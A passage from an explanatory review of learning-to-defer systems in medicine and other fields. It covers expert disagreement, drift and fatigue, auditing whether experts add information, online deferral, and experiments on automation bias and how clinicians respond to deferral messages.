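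Joint training has its clearest advantage when the classifier is too limited to learn everything and the expert's strengths follow a pattern visible in the input. The large gains all come from tests of this kind, mostly with simulated experts. If data are scarce and a linear model is adequate, the exact search is the strongest option. Joint training also doesn't require retraining a large model. For ImageNet-16H, Mozannar and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained network.

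A separate rejector makes more sense when the classifier is already accurate, when nobody can retrain it, or when the price of the expert's time keeps changing. If the experts change often, the conformal method requires the least new data, provided each expert has answered enough past cases in every category. Mozannar and colleagues, who made the strongest case for joint training, still advise developers to start by comparing two separately learned confidence estimates.

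## Experts who err, disagree and tire, 2019 to 2026

A hospital needs to know how often its radiologists are right, however it trains its rejector. In the examples so far, the radiologist had a fixed accuracy on each kind of scan, and the correct diagnosis was known. Real doctors' accuracy varies more, and the diagnosis treated as correct is often another doctor's opinion.

### Disagreement, inconsistency and drift

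Two radiologists may disagree about the same scan. A hospital that knows their strengths can choose between them or have both read it. A single radiologist may also be inconsistent, calling a scan healthy on Monday and diseased on Thursday. Learning to defer allows for this because $q(x)$ is a probability, but inconsistency limits how high $q(x)$ can be. A radiologist's accuracy may also drift, for example by falling over a long shift or rising over the first years of a career. A single $q(x)$ can't describe drift, because the best decision about a scan may depend on when it arrives.

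*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with each other 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. When two readings of a scan differ, at least one is wrong, so a radiologist who contradicts their own reading on 20 of 100 scans has made at least 20 errors in 200 readings, an error rate of at least 10%. Two colleagues who disagree on 25 of 100 scans have an average error rate of at least 12.5%. The true rates may be much higher, because two readings that agree can both be wrong. The paper also cites a comparison of referral and final diagnoses for 280 patients, which matched exactly for 12% and differed significantly for 21%.

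Experts also differ in overall skill. In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report accuracies of about 80%, 89% and 94% for three experts who looked for airspace opacity on chest X-rays.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites two radiology studies as examples of drift. In a mammography study with 197 radiologists, specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The other study compared 117,402 preliminary reports by radiology residents with the versions reviewed by senior staff. The differences grew as the workday went on and shrank after the midday break, but they shrank by less towards the end of the week.

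### Predicting which cases doctors will dispute

If a hospital can predict which cases doctors will disagree on, it can send them to a second doctor before anybody makes a mistake. Raghu and colleagues tested whether disagreement is predictable, using retinal photographs that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. On more than 20% of the photographs, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

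If a share $p_k$ of the doctors gives a photograph grade $k$, the chance that two randomly drawn grades differ is

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

For example, it is 42% with seven grades of 1 and three of 2. To predict this number, one can train a classifier to predict the spread of grades and then apply the formula, or train a model on the disagreement itself.

The first method gives wrong estimates when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two patients have photographs that look the same but have different medical histories. Every doctor gives the first patient grade 1 and the second grade 3, so the doctors never disagree. A classifier that uses only the photographs predicts grades 1 and 3 with equal probability, and the formula turns this into a 50% chance of disagreement. A model trained on disagreement learns the correct answer, zero. Raghu and colleagues prove that the first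 method has a bias of this kind whenever the photograph omits relevant information.

In practice the difference was small. The best direct model predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.766 for the best classifier-based model. Another test used photographs with a diagnosis that three doctors had agreed on through discussion, which can expose a mistake that most doctors share. The direct model predicted where the majority grade would differ from this diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the classifier-based model. In ranking the photographs by how far individual grades differed from the agreed diagnosis, the direct model did about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the classifier-based model did about as well as one based on four. Either model could replace several doctors for this purpose, which seems more important than the gap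 between them.

### When the reference label is an opinion

Few data sets include a diagnosis that doctors have settled by discussion. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues point out that in medical imaging there may be no definitive label, because nobody took a tissue sample. Developers then treat one doctor's reading, or a majority vote, as the truth.

This can reverse a comparison between a model and an expert. Suppose radiologist A labels 1,000 scans yes or no and gets 900 right. Radiologist B gets 950 right, and B's errors are unrelated to A's. A model trained on A's labels also gets 900 right, and it shares 80 of A's 100 errors.

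| | Actually right | Agrees with A's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90% | 100% |
| Radiologist B | 95% | 86% |
| Model | 90% | 96% |

A rejector that learned from A's labels would keep almost every scan, although B is the better reader. B is counted as wrong on every scan that B reads correctly and A misreads. More scans labeled by A wouldn't help, because A would make the same kinds of error on them.

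A majority vote is usually a better reference, but it favors readers who take part in it. If five readers answered by tossing coins, each would still match the majority 69% of the time. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, avoid this by scoring each of five radiologists against the majority of the other four. The reference can still contain mistakes that all five tend to make.

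Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues build their training labels with CROWDLAB, which combines several experts' answers with a classifier's predictions and gives each resulting label a confidence score. They keep only labels that score above 0.5. This makes good use of noisy answers, but the classifier's predictions influence the labels it is trained on, so some of its errors may be treated as correct. Where possible, it is safer to establish labels by following patients for two years, as in the Dutch breast screening study.

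### Few answers, or none

Most medical data sets contain a diagnosis for each case but no record of what a particular doctor would have said. On CIFAR10H, Mozannar and Sontag used a second network to fill in the missing answers. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer and colleagues, 2023) as another of this kind.

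According to Bary and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for incomplete data. Suppose a radiologist has read 500 of 5,000 scans. From those 500, the algorithm estimates the chance that the radiologist would have read each of the others correctly. It then retrains the model on all 5,000 scans, counting a missing answer with an estimated 90% chance of being right as nine-tenths right and one-tenth wrong. The retrained model gives new estimates, and the two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

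In both approaches, everything the model learns about the radiologist's skill comes from the 500 readings. The extra scans only help it learn what scans look like. If an earlier system had deferred all of the 500 scans the radiologist read, the readings may be a poor guide to the radiologist's skill on other scans.

It also takes many answers to detect how people's skill differs between categories. Mozannar and Sontag report that people on CIFAR10H were right about 91.0% of the cats and 97.8% of the horses. A developer would need about 90 answers in each category to make that gap twice as large as its standard error. Some medical categories may not have 90 cases.

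### Doctors whom the system has not met

A hospital can't retrain its system every time a temporary doctor arrives. Tailor and colleagues therefore train a rejector on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small set of examples, each containing a case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. They suggest that a radiologist could read a few old scans as a warm-up before a shift.

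The best version turns each example into a list of numbers and averages the lists to describe the expert. The rejector then uses this description and the new case to decide whether to defer. A refinement gives more weight to examples that resemble the new case, so a doctor who is inaccurate overall can still receive the kind of case they read well. A simpler version starts with a rejector for the average expert and retrains it briefly on the new expert's examples.

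An artificial test shows why the average expert is a poor substitute for the one on duty. Three simulated experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, an average of 59%. In one region of the data, the model could only guess between two categories, so it was right 50% of the time. The best fixed rule would defer the whole region because 59% is better than 50%, even when the expert on duty was almost always wrong. The adaptive system deferred nothing to the worst expert and the whole region to the best one.

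Tailor and colleagues then used photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. Their simulated experts were always right on a few categories and right with a fixed probability on the others. Half of the experts in the test were new to the system. Adaptation helped less as the experts' skills became more alike.

Each set of examples contained 50 photographs, 50 traffic signs or 140 skin lesions. The CIFAR-10 sets had about five examples per category. Five examples can distinguish an expert who knows a category perfectly from one who is right 10% of the time, but not a CIFAR10H worker with 91% accuracy from one with 98%. The method may therefore be much less useful for a group of well-trained radiologists with similar skills.

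When the system had no examples from an expert, it classified nearly 99% of cases itself. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe because the system has no information about that expert. In a hospital, though, the model would then read the hardest scans alone even when a qualified doctor was available. They also offer the more sensible fallback of treating an unknown expert as an average one.

### Testing whether experts add information

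Before collecting any of this data, a hospital might ask whether its doctors know anything that the model doesn't. Comparing their accuracy won't answer the question, because a doctor can use valuable information badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for it:

1. Pair patients whose recorded data are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. In each pair, swap the doctors' two decisions with a probability of one half. Repeat this for all the pairs to create, say, 1,000 altered data sets.
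3. Count how often an altered data set has no more errors than the real one.

If the doctors have no extra information, swapping their decisions for the two patients should make no difference on average, because the patients don't differ in any relevant way. If the real decisions are better than nearly all the altered ones, the doctors must be using something outside the recorded data.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine measurements and facts about the patient. The researchers counted admitting a patient as right if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and discharging one as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within that time.

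The doctors admitted 86% of the patients and were right in 55% of cases. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right in 79% of cases, but it missed 27% of the patients who had one of these bad outcomes, while the doctors missed about 1%. A more cautious rule, which admitted everyone with a score above 1, missed about 2% and was still right more often than the doctors, at 60%.

The test nevertheless found that the doctors had information the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, 44 pairs differed in both decision and outcome. In 42 of those, doctors had admitted the patient who had a bad outcome and discharged the one who did not. The doctors might have known, for instance, that a patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

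One weakness is that admitting a patient may affect the outcome, because patients in hospital are more likely to have a procedure. A separate specialist usually decided on procedures, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The test also shows only that the nine inputs leave something out. A better model with access to the patient's medication might remove the doctors' advantage. No two scans are identical, so for scans a hospital could instead pair patients who get the same score from the model.

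The result also shows a limit of deferral. A rejector must choose between the doctor's answer and the model's, and on accuracy alone it would seldom defer to these doctors. A system that combined the score with the doctor's judgment could use information from both.

However, extra information has practical value only if it changes a decision. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of disease. A radiologist's reading would raise this to 60% in a third of such cases and lower it to 15% in the rest. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, the hospital should treat only the patients at 60%, and the readings prevent about seven errors per 100 patients. If the hospital instead treats everyone above 10% risk, it will treat all of these patients whatever the radiologist finds.

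Shah and colleagues measured how much radiologists add to a model's predictions, using 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists and five conditions. When both kinds of error counted equally, radiologists tended to help decisions most on the cases where they most improved the model's probabilities (an average rank correlation of 0.48). When missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, the correlation was about zero. When a false alarm counted five times as much as missed disease, only 7 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition had any estimated value for decisions. Even among the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, 97% had no such value. A hospital should therefore decide how much each error matters before it tests whether its doctors add anything.

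### An expert who is better in the morning

Suppose a radiologist is right on 92% of scans in the morning and 78% in the afternoon, and reads the same number in each. The model is right on 86% all day. A rejector that uses the radiologist's average of 85% never defers, so the system's accuracy is 86%. A rejector that accounts for the time of day defers every morning scan to the radiologist and leaves every afternoon scan to the model, which raises accuracy to 89%.

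Knowing the time of day helps only if the radiologist is more accurate than the model at one time and less accurate at another. If the radiologist's afternoon accuracy were 88%, the best policy would be to defer all day.

Mou and colleagues replace $q(x)$ with $q_t(x)$, the chance that the expert is right on case $x$ at time $t$, and otherwise leave the optimal rule unchanged. One version of their system learns a separate deferral score for each position in a working session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case. At each step, the network receives the new case and whether the expert was right on the most recent case that could be checked.

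In their first test, Mou and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs and simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real CIFAR10H workers. Each worker had labelled 200 photographs in one session, which the researchers compressed into 50 steps. The researchers later replayed the workers' actual answers.

| Worker | Change in accuracy | Ordinary deferral | Score for each step | Recurrent network | Recurrent network's gain with real answers (95% interval) |
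|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | Nearly perfect, then a collapse | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 3.8 points (1.7 to 6.0) |
| 1004 | Brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points (0.5 to 3.3) |
| 54 | Late decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9) |

The replay is valuable because real people make more mistakes on difficult photographs, while the simulated experts' errors depended only on the time. But it doesn't test the system on a new working day, because Mou and colleagues derived each worker's accuracy curve from the same 200 answers. During training, the system had already learned when that worker's lapse would come, and most of the gain came from learning this timing in advance. Without any feedback about the worker's recent answers, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points in the simulated test.

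Feedback helped somewhat more when the expert departed from the learned pattern, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points when their accuracy unexpectedly fell by 15 points. The recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than ordinary deferral when sessions ran ten steps longer than in training and worker 54's accuracy was ten points lower than expected. The version with a score for each step, which reused its last score for the extra steps, stayed ahead of ordinary deferral in all such tests.

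Only 18 of 2,571 workers lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. Nine of them, including Worker 454, failed the data set's attention checks.

For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the weekly pattern from the study of residents' reports and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists, about 70% to 89%. Drift within this range was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they exaggerated it until the simulated expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. The average AUROC then rose from 0.792 to 0.836 with the recurrent network, and from 0.774 to 0.806 with a pattern from the emergency department. They call this a stress test, not an estimate of real performance. It shows that the method can follow an expert whose accuracy drifts strongly, but the need to exaggerate suggests that ordinary tiredness may not justify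 a time-aware rejector. Before adopting one, a hospital should check whether its radiologists' accuracy ever crosses the model's.

Deferral can also cause the expert's fatigue. The simulation in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes that people tire only from the cases they receive, so earlier deferrals affect their accuracy on later ones. Giving each case to whoever is less likely to get it wrong is then no longer optimal. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of the first 50 scans they read in a day and 80% of any after that. The model is right on 90% of the 50 morning scans and 70% of the 50 harder afternoon scans. The usual rule defers all 100 because the radiologist is more accurate than the model in both halves of the day, and the system is right on 87.5%. If the model reads the morning scans instead, the radiologist is fresh for the afternoon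 ones and the system is right on 92.5%.

### An expert whom the system stops asking

To track drift in an expert's accuracy, a system needs to keep checking the expert's answers, but it gets them only for the cases it defers. Suppose the radiologist has a bad week and the estimate of their accuracy falls to 80%. The model is right on 86% of cases, so the rejector stops deferring. The radiologist may be back at 92% a week later, but the system has no new readings with which to update the estimate. An estimate that is too low can therefore last indefinitely, while one that is too high gets corrected because it leads to deferrals that reveal the expert's errors.

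Bad luck alone can make a rejector stop deferring to an accurate expert. A new radiologist who is right 92% of the time has a 19% chance of misreading at least two of their first ten scans. A rejector that relied only on those ten scans would then estimate the radiologist's accuracy at 80% or less and never defer to them again.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study a system that learns while in use, as experts come and go and their accuracy changes. The system learns only whether the option it chose was right, so it has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. In most cases it takes the option with the highest score, but in a small share it picks at random from all the categories and available experts.

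They prove a limit on regret, the extra cost of the system's choices compared with the best fixed rule of the same linear type. Under their assumptions, expected regret after $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The limit on regret per case therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Under a more favorable condition, four times as many are enough.

A hospital couldn't use this kind of exploration as it stands. With two possible diagnoses and three radiologists, the system has five options. If it explored on 5% of scans, it would give 1% of patients the diagnosis it considered less likely, purely to gather data. A hospital with an already trained model could limit exploration to the choice of radiologist.

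A more selective approach adds a bonus to uncertain estimates. After ten scans, an estimated accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points. If the bonus is one standard error, the radiologist scores 93% and continues to receive scans. After 200 scans at the same estimated accuracy, the bonus falls to about three points and the score to 83%, which is good reason to use the model instead.

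Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, use such a bonus for numerical predictions, where the system also learns to correct the expert's answers. A forecaster who always predicts temperatures that are too high looks worthless until the system has learned to subtract the error, and a system without a bonus might stop asking before then. On four test streams, their method had a lower total of errors and fees than seven methods that used the experts' answers uncorrected.

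To handle a radiologist who recovers after 200 poor readings, the system has to give old readings less weight or start afresh when it detects a change, since a bonus that shrinks with experience doesn't solve this problem. The system could also use its uncertainty to switch between deferral policies, as Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) do in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*. On fraud detection, their two methods beat the existing ones they tried.

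All of these methods need the correct answer soon after the expert's. In fraud review it may arrive within weeks, but a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Exploration can also add errors. If the radiologist's true accuracy is only 80%, sending them 20 extra scans that the model would read with 86% accuracy adds about one error.

The warm-up that Tailor and colleagues propose would avoid both problems. Once a week, a radiologist could read a few archived scans with known diagnoses, at no risk to patients. But this works only if the radiologist reads archived scans the same way as live ones the system has just deferred.

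## How people respond when a system defers or advises, 2020 to 2026

Radiologists may read a scan differently once they know a system has already processed it. Most tests of deferral don't account for this and use answers people gave with no system present. Experiments with people suggest that such tests can overstate or understate human accuracy on deferred cases. Many of these experiments study advice, where the person sees the model's prediction before deciding.

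### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, without enough checking. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe two kinds of error it causes. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as recalling a healthy woman because software marked a harmless spot on her mammogram. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it. People can also ignore good advice, often after seeing a system make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

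One way to measure how far advice moves people is the weight of advice. If $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate, the weight is

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the software's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved halfway towards the software's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. This weight is reasonable if the software is about as accurate as the pathologist and makes different mistakes. Harm arises when pathologists give wrong advice as much weight as right advice.

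Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with predictions from an AI model. The predictions improved accuracy overall and influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did. But wrong predictions also overturned estimates that had been right, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the model.

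### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

The best evidence that people can resist wrong advice comes from a software fault in a tool for screening reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them the tool, which scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool labeled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

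The fault gave the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so some displayed scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the scores that should have appeared and studied 11,802 referrals on which screeners had been free to decide.

The tool changed which referrals the screeners investigated. The overall share stayed at about 45%, but among referrals whose correct score was in the mandatory range, it rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after. The screeners didn't follow the display automatically, since they investigated 66% of all referrals shown as mandatory and 57% of those shown as mandatory by mistake.

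The screeners were better at noticing when the score understated the danger. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They were often right to be suspicious, as more than half of the investigated referrals with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated referrals.

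This doesn't necessarily mean that the screeners recognised wrong scores as wrong. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information. A screener who judged from those sources would often have reached the right decision without noticing anything odd about the score. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. Because the fault was an accident, De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary the conditions to find out what had protected the screeners, but they think access to the original records was a key factor. A radiologist who has only the scan that the model processed lacks this protection.

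### Wrong advice on mammograms

Experiments with mammograms are much less reassuring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

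| Experience | Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, got most ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the gap between the last two columns overstates the harm, because it also includes the benefit of right suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with unaided reading, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. If, for example, the very experienced group would have rated 70% of mammograms correctly without help, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 25. A wrong BI-RADS rating also does not always mean a missed cancer.

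*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms alone, then read them again six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The readers made many omission errors when using the software. On the 14 cancers it missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39%.

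For 14 healthy women for whom the software raised false alarms, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software marked three areas, with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without the software, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case the same reliance on the software helped with false alarms and hurt with missed cancers.

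The test was designed to include many of the software's errors, and the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Software that missed fewer would do less damage in practice, but readers who rarely see it fail might trust it even more.

### Does professional experience protect people?

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's blood vessels, with and without software that sometimes marked harmless features. Of the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the software and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

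Automation bias may also depend on who is tested and on what task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four had tested professionals on tasks from their own work. Most of the nine had used paid online workers, who gain by finishing quickly, or had given professionals unfamiliar tasks. The few that found automation bias among professionals on realistic tasks had much weaker evidence for it.

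This count covers studies that differed in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of doing one's own job. The mammography experiments are hard to reconcile with the count, because they tested radiologists on familiar work and found large effects. But no patient's health depended on the answers in those experiments, while the hotline screeners were making real decisions about children. A reasonable conclusion is that bias is weaker when professionals have a stake in the outcome and information of their own, but that experience alone doesn't remove it.

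People can also follow other people too readily. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers gave the final opinion after a first reading by either a colleague or an AI model. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if it came from the model as if it came from a colleague. A hospital that removes the software to avoid automation bias may therefore still have readers who defer too much to each other.

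### Saying that the model deferred

When a system defers, it can withhold its prediction, so the person has no wrong advice to follow. But they may still react to being told that it deferred. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* by asking people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. This is hard to judge when the animal is distant or camouflaged.

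The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each one 80 photographs on which a model had deferred. Participants saw 20 photographs with no message about the model, 20 with a message that it had deferred, 20 with its prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. The table shows participants' accuracy. The two approximate figures were calculated from the published averages.

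| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants did better when they were told that the system had deferred, and worse when they were shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated harder because they took the deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult, but the study didn't measure effort or time.

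There is better evidence on why the prediction hurt. When the deferral wasn't mentioned, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the model on photographs that it classified correctly, so a right prediction could correct few answers. On photographs that the model got wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to sway. Participants were also more likely to adopt the model's prediction when they had little confidence in their own answer.

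### Withholding one diagnosis out of three

A medical system often makes several predictions about the same patient and may defer on only some of them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied this situation with 259 clinicians and written cases based on 45 patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none. The clinicians estimated the likelihood of each condition and decided whether to treat it.

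Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions the researchers had chosen to withhold. Those clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Of the 135 predictions, they picked 28 on which the model was nearly always wrong. The table covers only these 28.

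| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong AI predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and replacing them with a deferral message recovered five. The recovery came entirely from fewer unneeded treatments. Clinicians who got the deferral message missed needed treatments as often as those who saw wrong predictions, and 11 percentage points more often than those working without AI. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

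The evidence for this harm is weaker than it may appear from the table. Jabbour and colleagues chose diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting the data, and withholding the predictions restored it almost completely. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses and the remaining seven-point gap in treatment accuracy were not.

Another weakness is that clinicians always saw the unaided patients first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any difference between working without AI and working with it. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random and both groups handled their AI cases at the same stage.

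Using the true diagnoses was a sensible way to study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the rejector, but no hospital could do this. A real rejector would let some wrong predictions through and withhold many right ones, so clinicians would lose some helpful advice. On the other 107 predictions, where the model was usually right, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time without AI and 81% to 83% with it.

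Weighted by the numbers of bad predictions (28) and good ones (107), treatment accuracy comes to roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones withheld. The model was therefore probably still worth having, even though its wrong predictions misled clinicians.

### Why the two studies disagree

Bondi and colleagues found that a deferral message improved accuracy, while Jabbour and colleagues found that people who got one missed more diagnoses. The simplest explanation is that the deferral removed all of the model's answers from the screen in the first study but only some in the second. Each wildlife photograph had one question, so a deferral left no model answer to see. A clinician might see a high score for pneumonia, a low one for COPD and a deferral for heart failure. The pneumonia score offers a ready explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may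 make heart failure seem less likely.

Clinicians may also have taken a deferral to mean that the model had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that a deferral did not mean this. The share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI among clinicians who had never used AI at work, and 2 points higher among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the clinicians who had used AI were also older and more often physicians.

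The studies also used different baselines. When participants in the wildlife study saw no message, they still knew they were working with a model, because they had practised with it and saw its messages on other photographs. The study therefore compares ways of handing over a case, but has no condition in which people worked as if no system existed. Jabbour and colleagues included such a condition, but participants always completed it first.

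The results also conflict less on similar cases. On wildlife photographs that the model got wrong, participants performed at about chance whether or not they knew it had deferred, unless they saw only the wrong prediction. Nearly all the predictions that Jabbour and colleagues withheld were wrong. So neither study shows that a deferral message helps people on cases the model gets wrong.

Finally, members of the public paid a flat fee may be able to increase their effort more than clinicians can. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, but their accuracy didn't rise. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other tasks or for experts, though the message also helped the two wildlife experts who took their survey.

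### The thousand scans again

In the hospital example, the system is 95.6% accurate if the radiologist reads 90% of the 200 deferred scans correctly. If the radiologist read only 80% correctly because they knew the model had deferred, system accuracy would fall to 93.6%, below the model's 94.6% accuracy alone.

Even if the radiologist lost only seven points, as the clinicians did on treatment decisions, system accuracy would be 94.2%, still below the model's. If the radiologist gained 3.5 points, as the wildlife participants did, it would be 96.3%. Neither study involved radiologists, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show that how people respond to a deferral can matter more than the differences between most of the training methods researchers have compared.

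Accuracy can also stay the same while the errors become more harmful. In an earlier version of the example, the radiologist's 20 errors were 15 false alarms and five missed tumours. If there were ten of each instead, accuracy would still be 90%, but the weighted harm would rise from 60 to 100, counting each missed tumour as nine false alarms. A hospital that tests a deferral message should therefore count missed tumours separately.

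### Hiding the prediction

Hiding the model's prediction on deferred cases is the easiest remedy, and both studies give it some support. But it helps only if the hidden predictions are wrong often enough. In the wildlife study, showing a correct prediction added 5.1 points and showing a wrong one subtracted 8.7, so showing predictions would help overall if the model were right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases.

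The model in the hospital example would have been right on 85% of the deferred scans. If the same effects applied, showing its predictions would raise the radiologist's accuracy by about three points. The effects would probably differ, but the example shows why a hospital shouldn't hide predictions simply because the rejector deferred. Many deferred predictions are right, and a rejector may defer only because the radiologist is slightly better.

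A hospital that hides some predictions also has to decide what the message to clinicians should say. If clinicians take a missing prediction to mean "no disease", the hospital could hide all of a patient's predictions whenever the model defers on one. That would remove the misleading contrast between shown and hidden predictions, but it would also withhold the good ones. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this option.

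### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the model's. Ziadeh and Knoche cite several studies in which people relied on AI more appropriately, and sometimes decided more accurately, when they had formed a view first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that made people think before accepting advice. The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation, but people liked them less.

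When a model advises on every case, having the radiologist decide first takes away most of the time the model could save. In a deferral system it takes away much less, because the radiologist has to read the deferred scans anyway. The hospital would also get a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the prediction, which is needed to train the rejector. Answers given after advice can't replace this record, because if wrong predictions mislead the radiologist on many scans, a rejector trained on the final answers will underestimate how good the radiologist is alone.

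Recording a radiologist's first answer doesn't guarantee a good final decision, because the radiologist may still abandon a correct answer, especially on a difficult scan. A hospital can count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right.

### Prediction sets

A system can also narrow the choice by using conformal prediction to produce a set of plausible labels, from which the person then picks.

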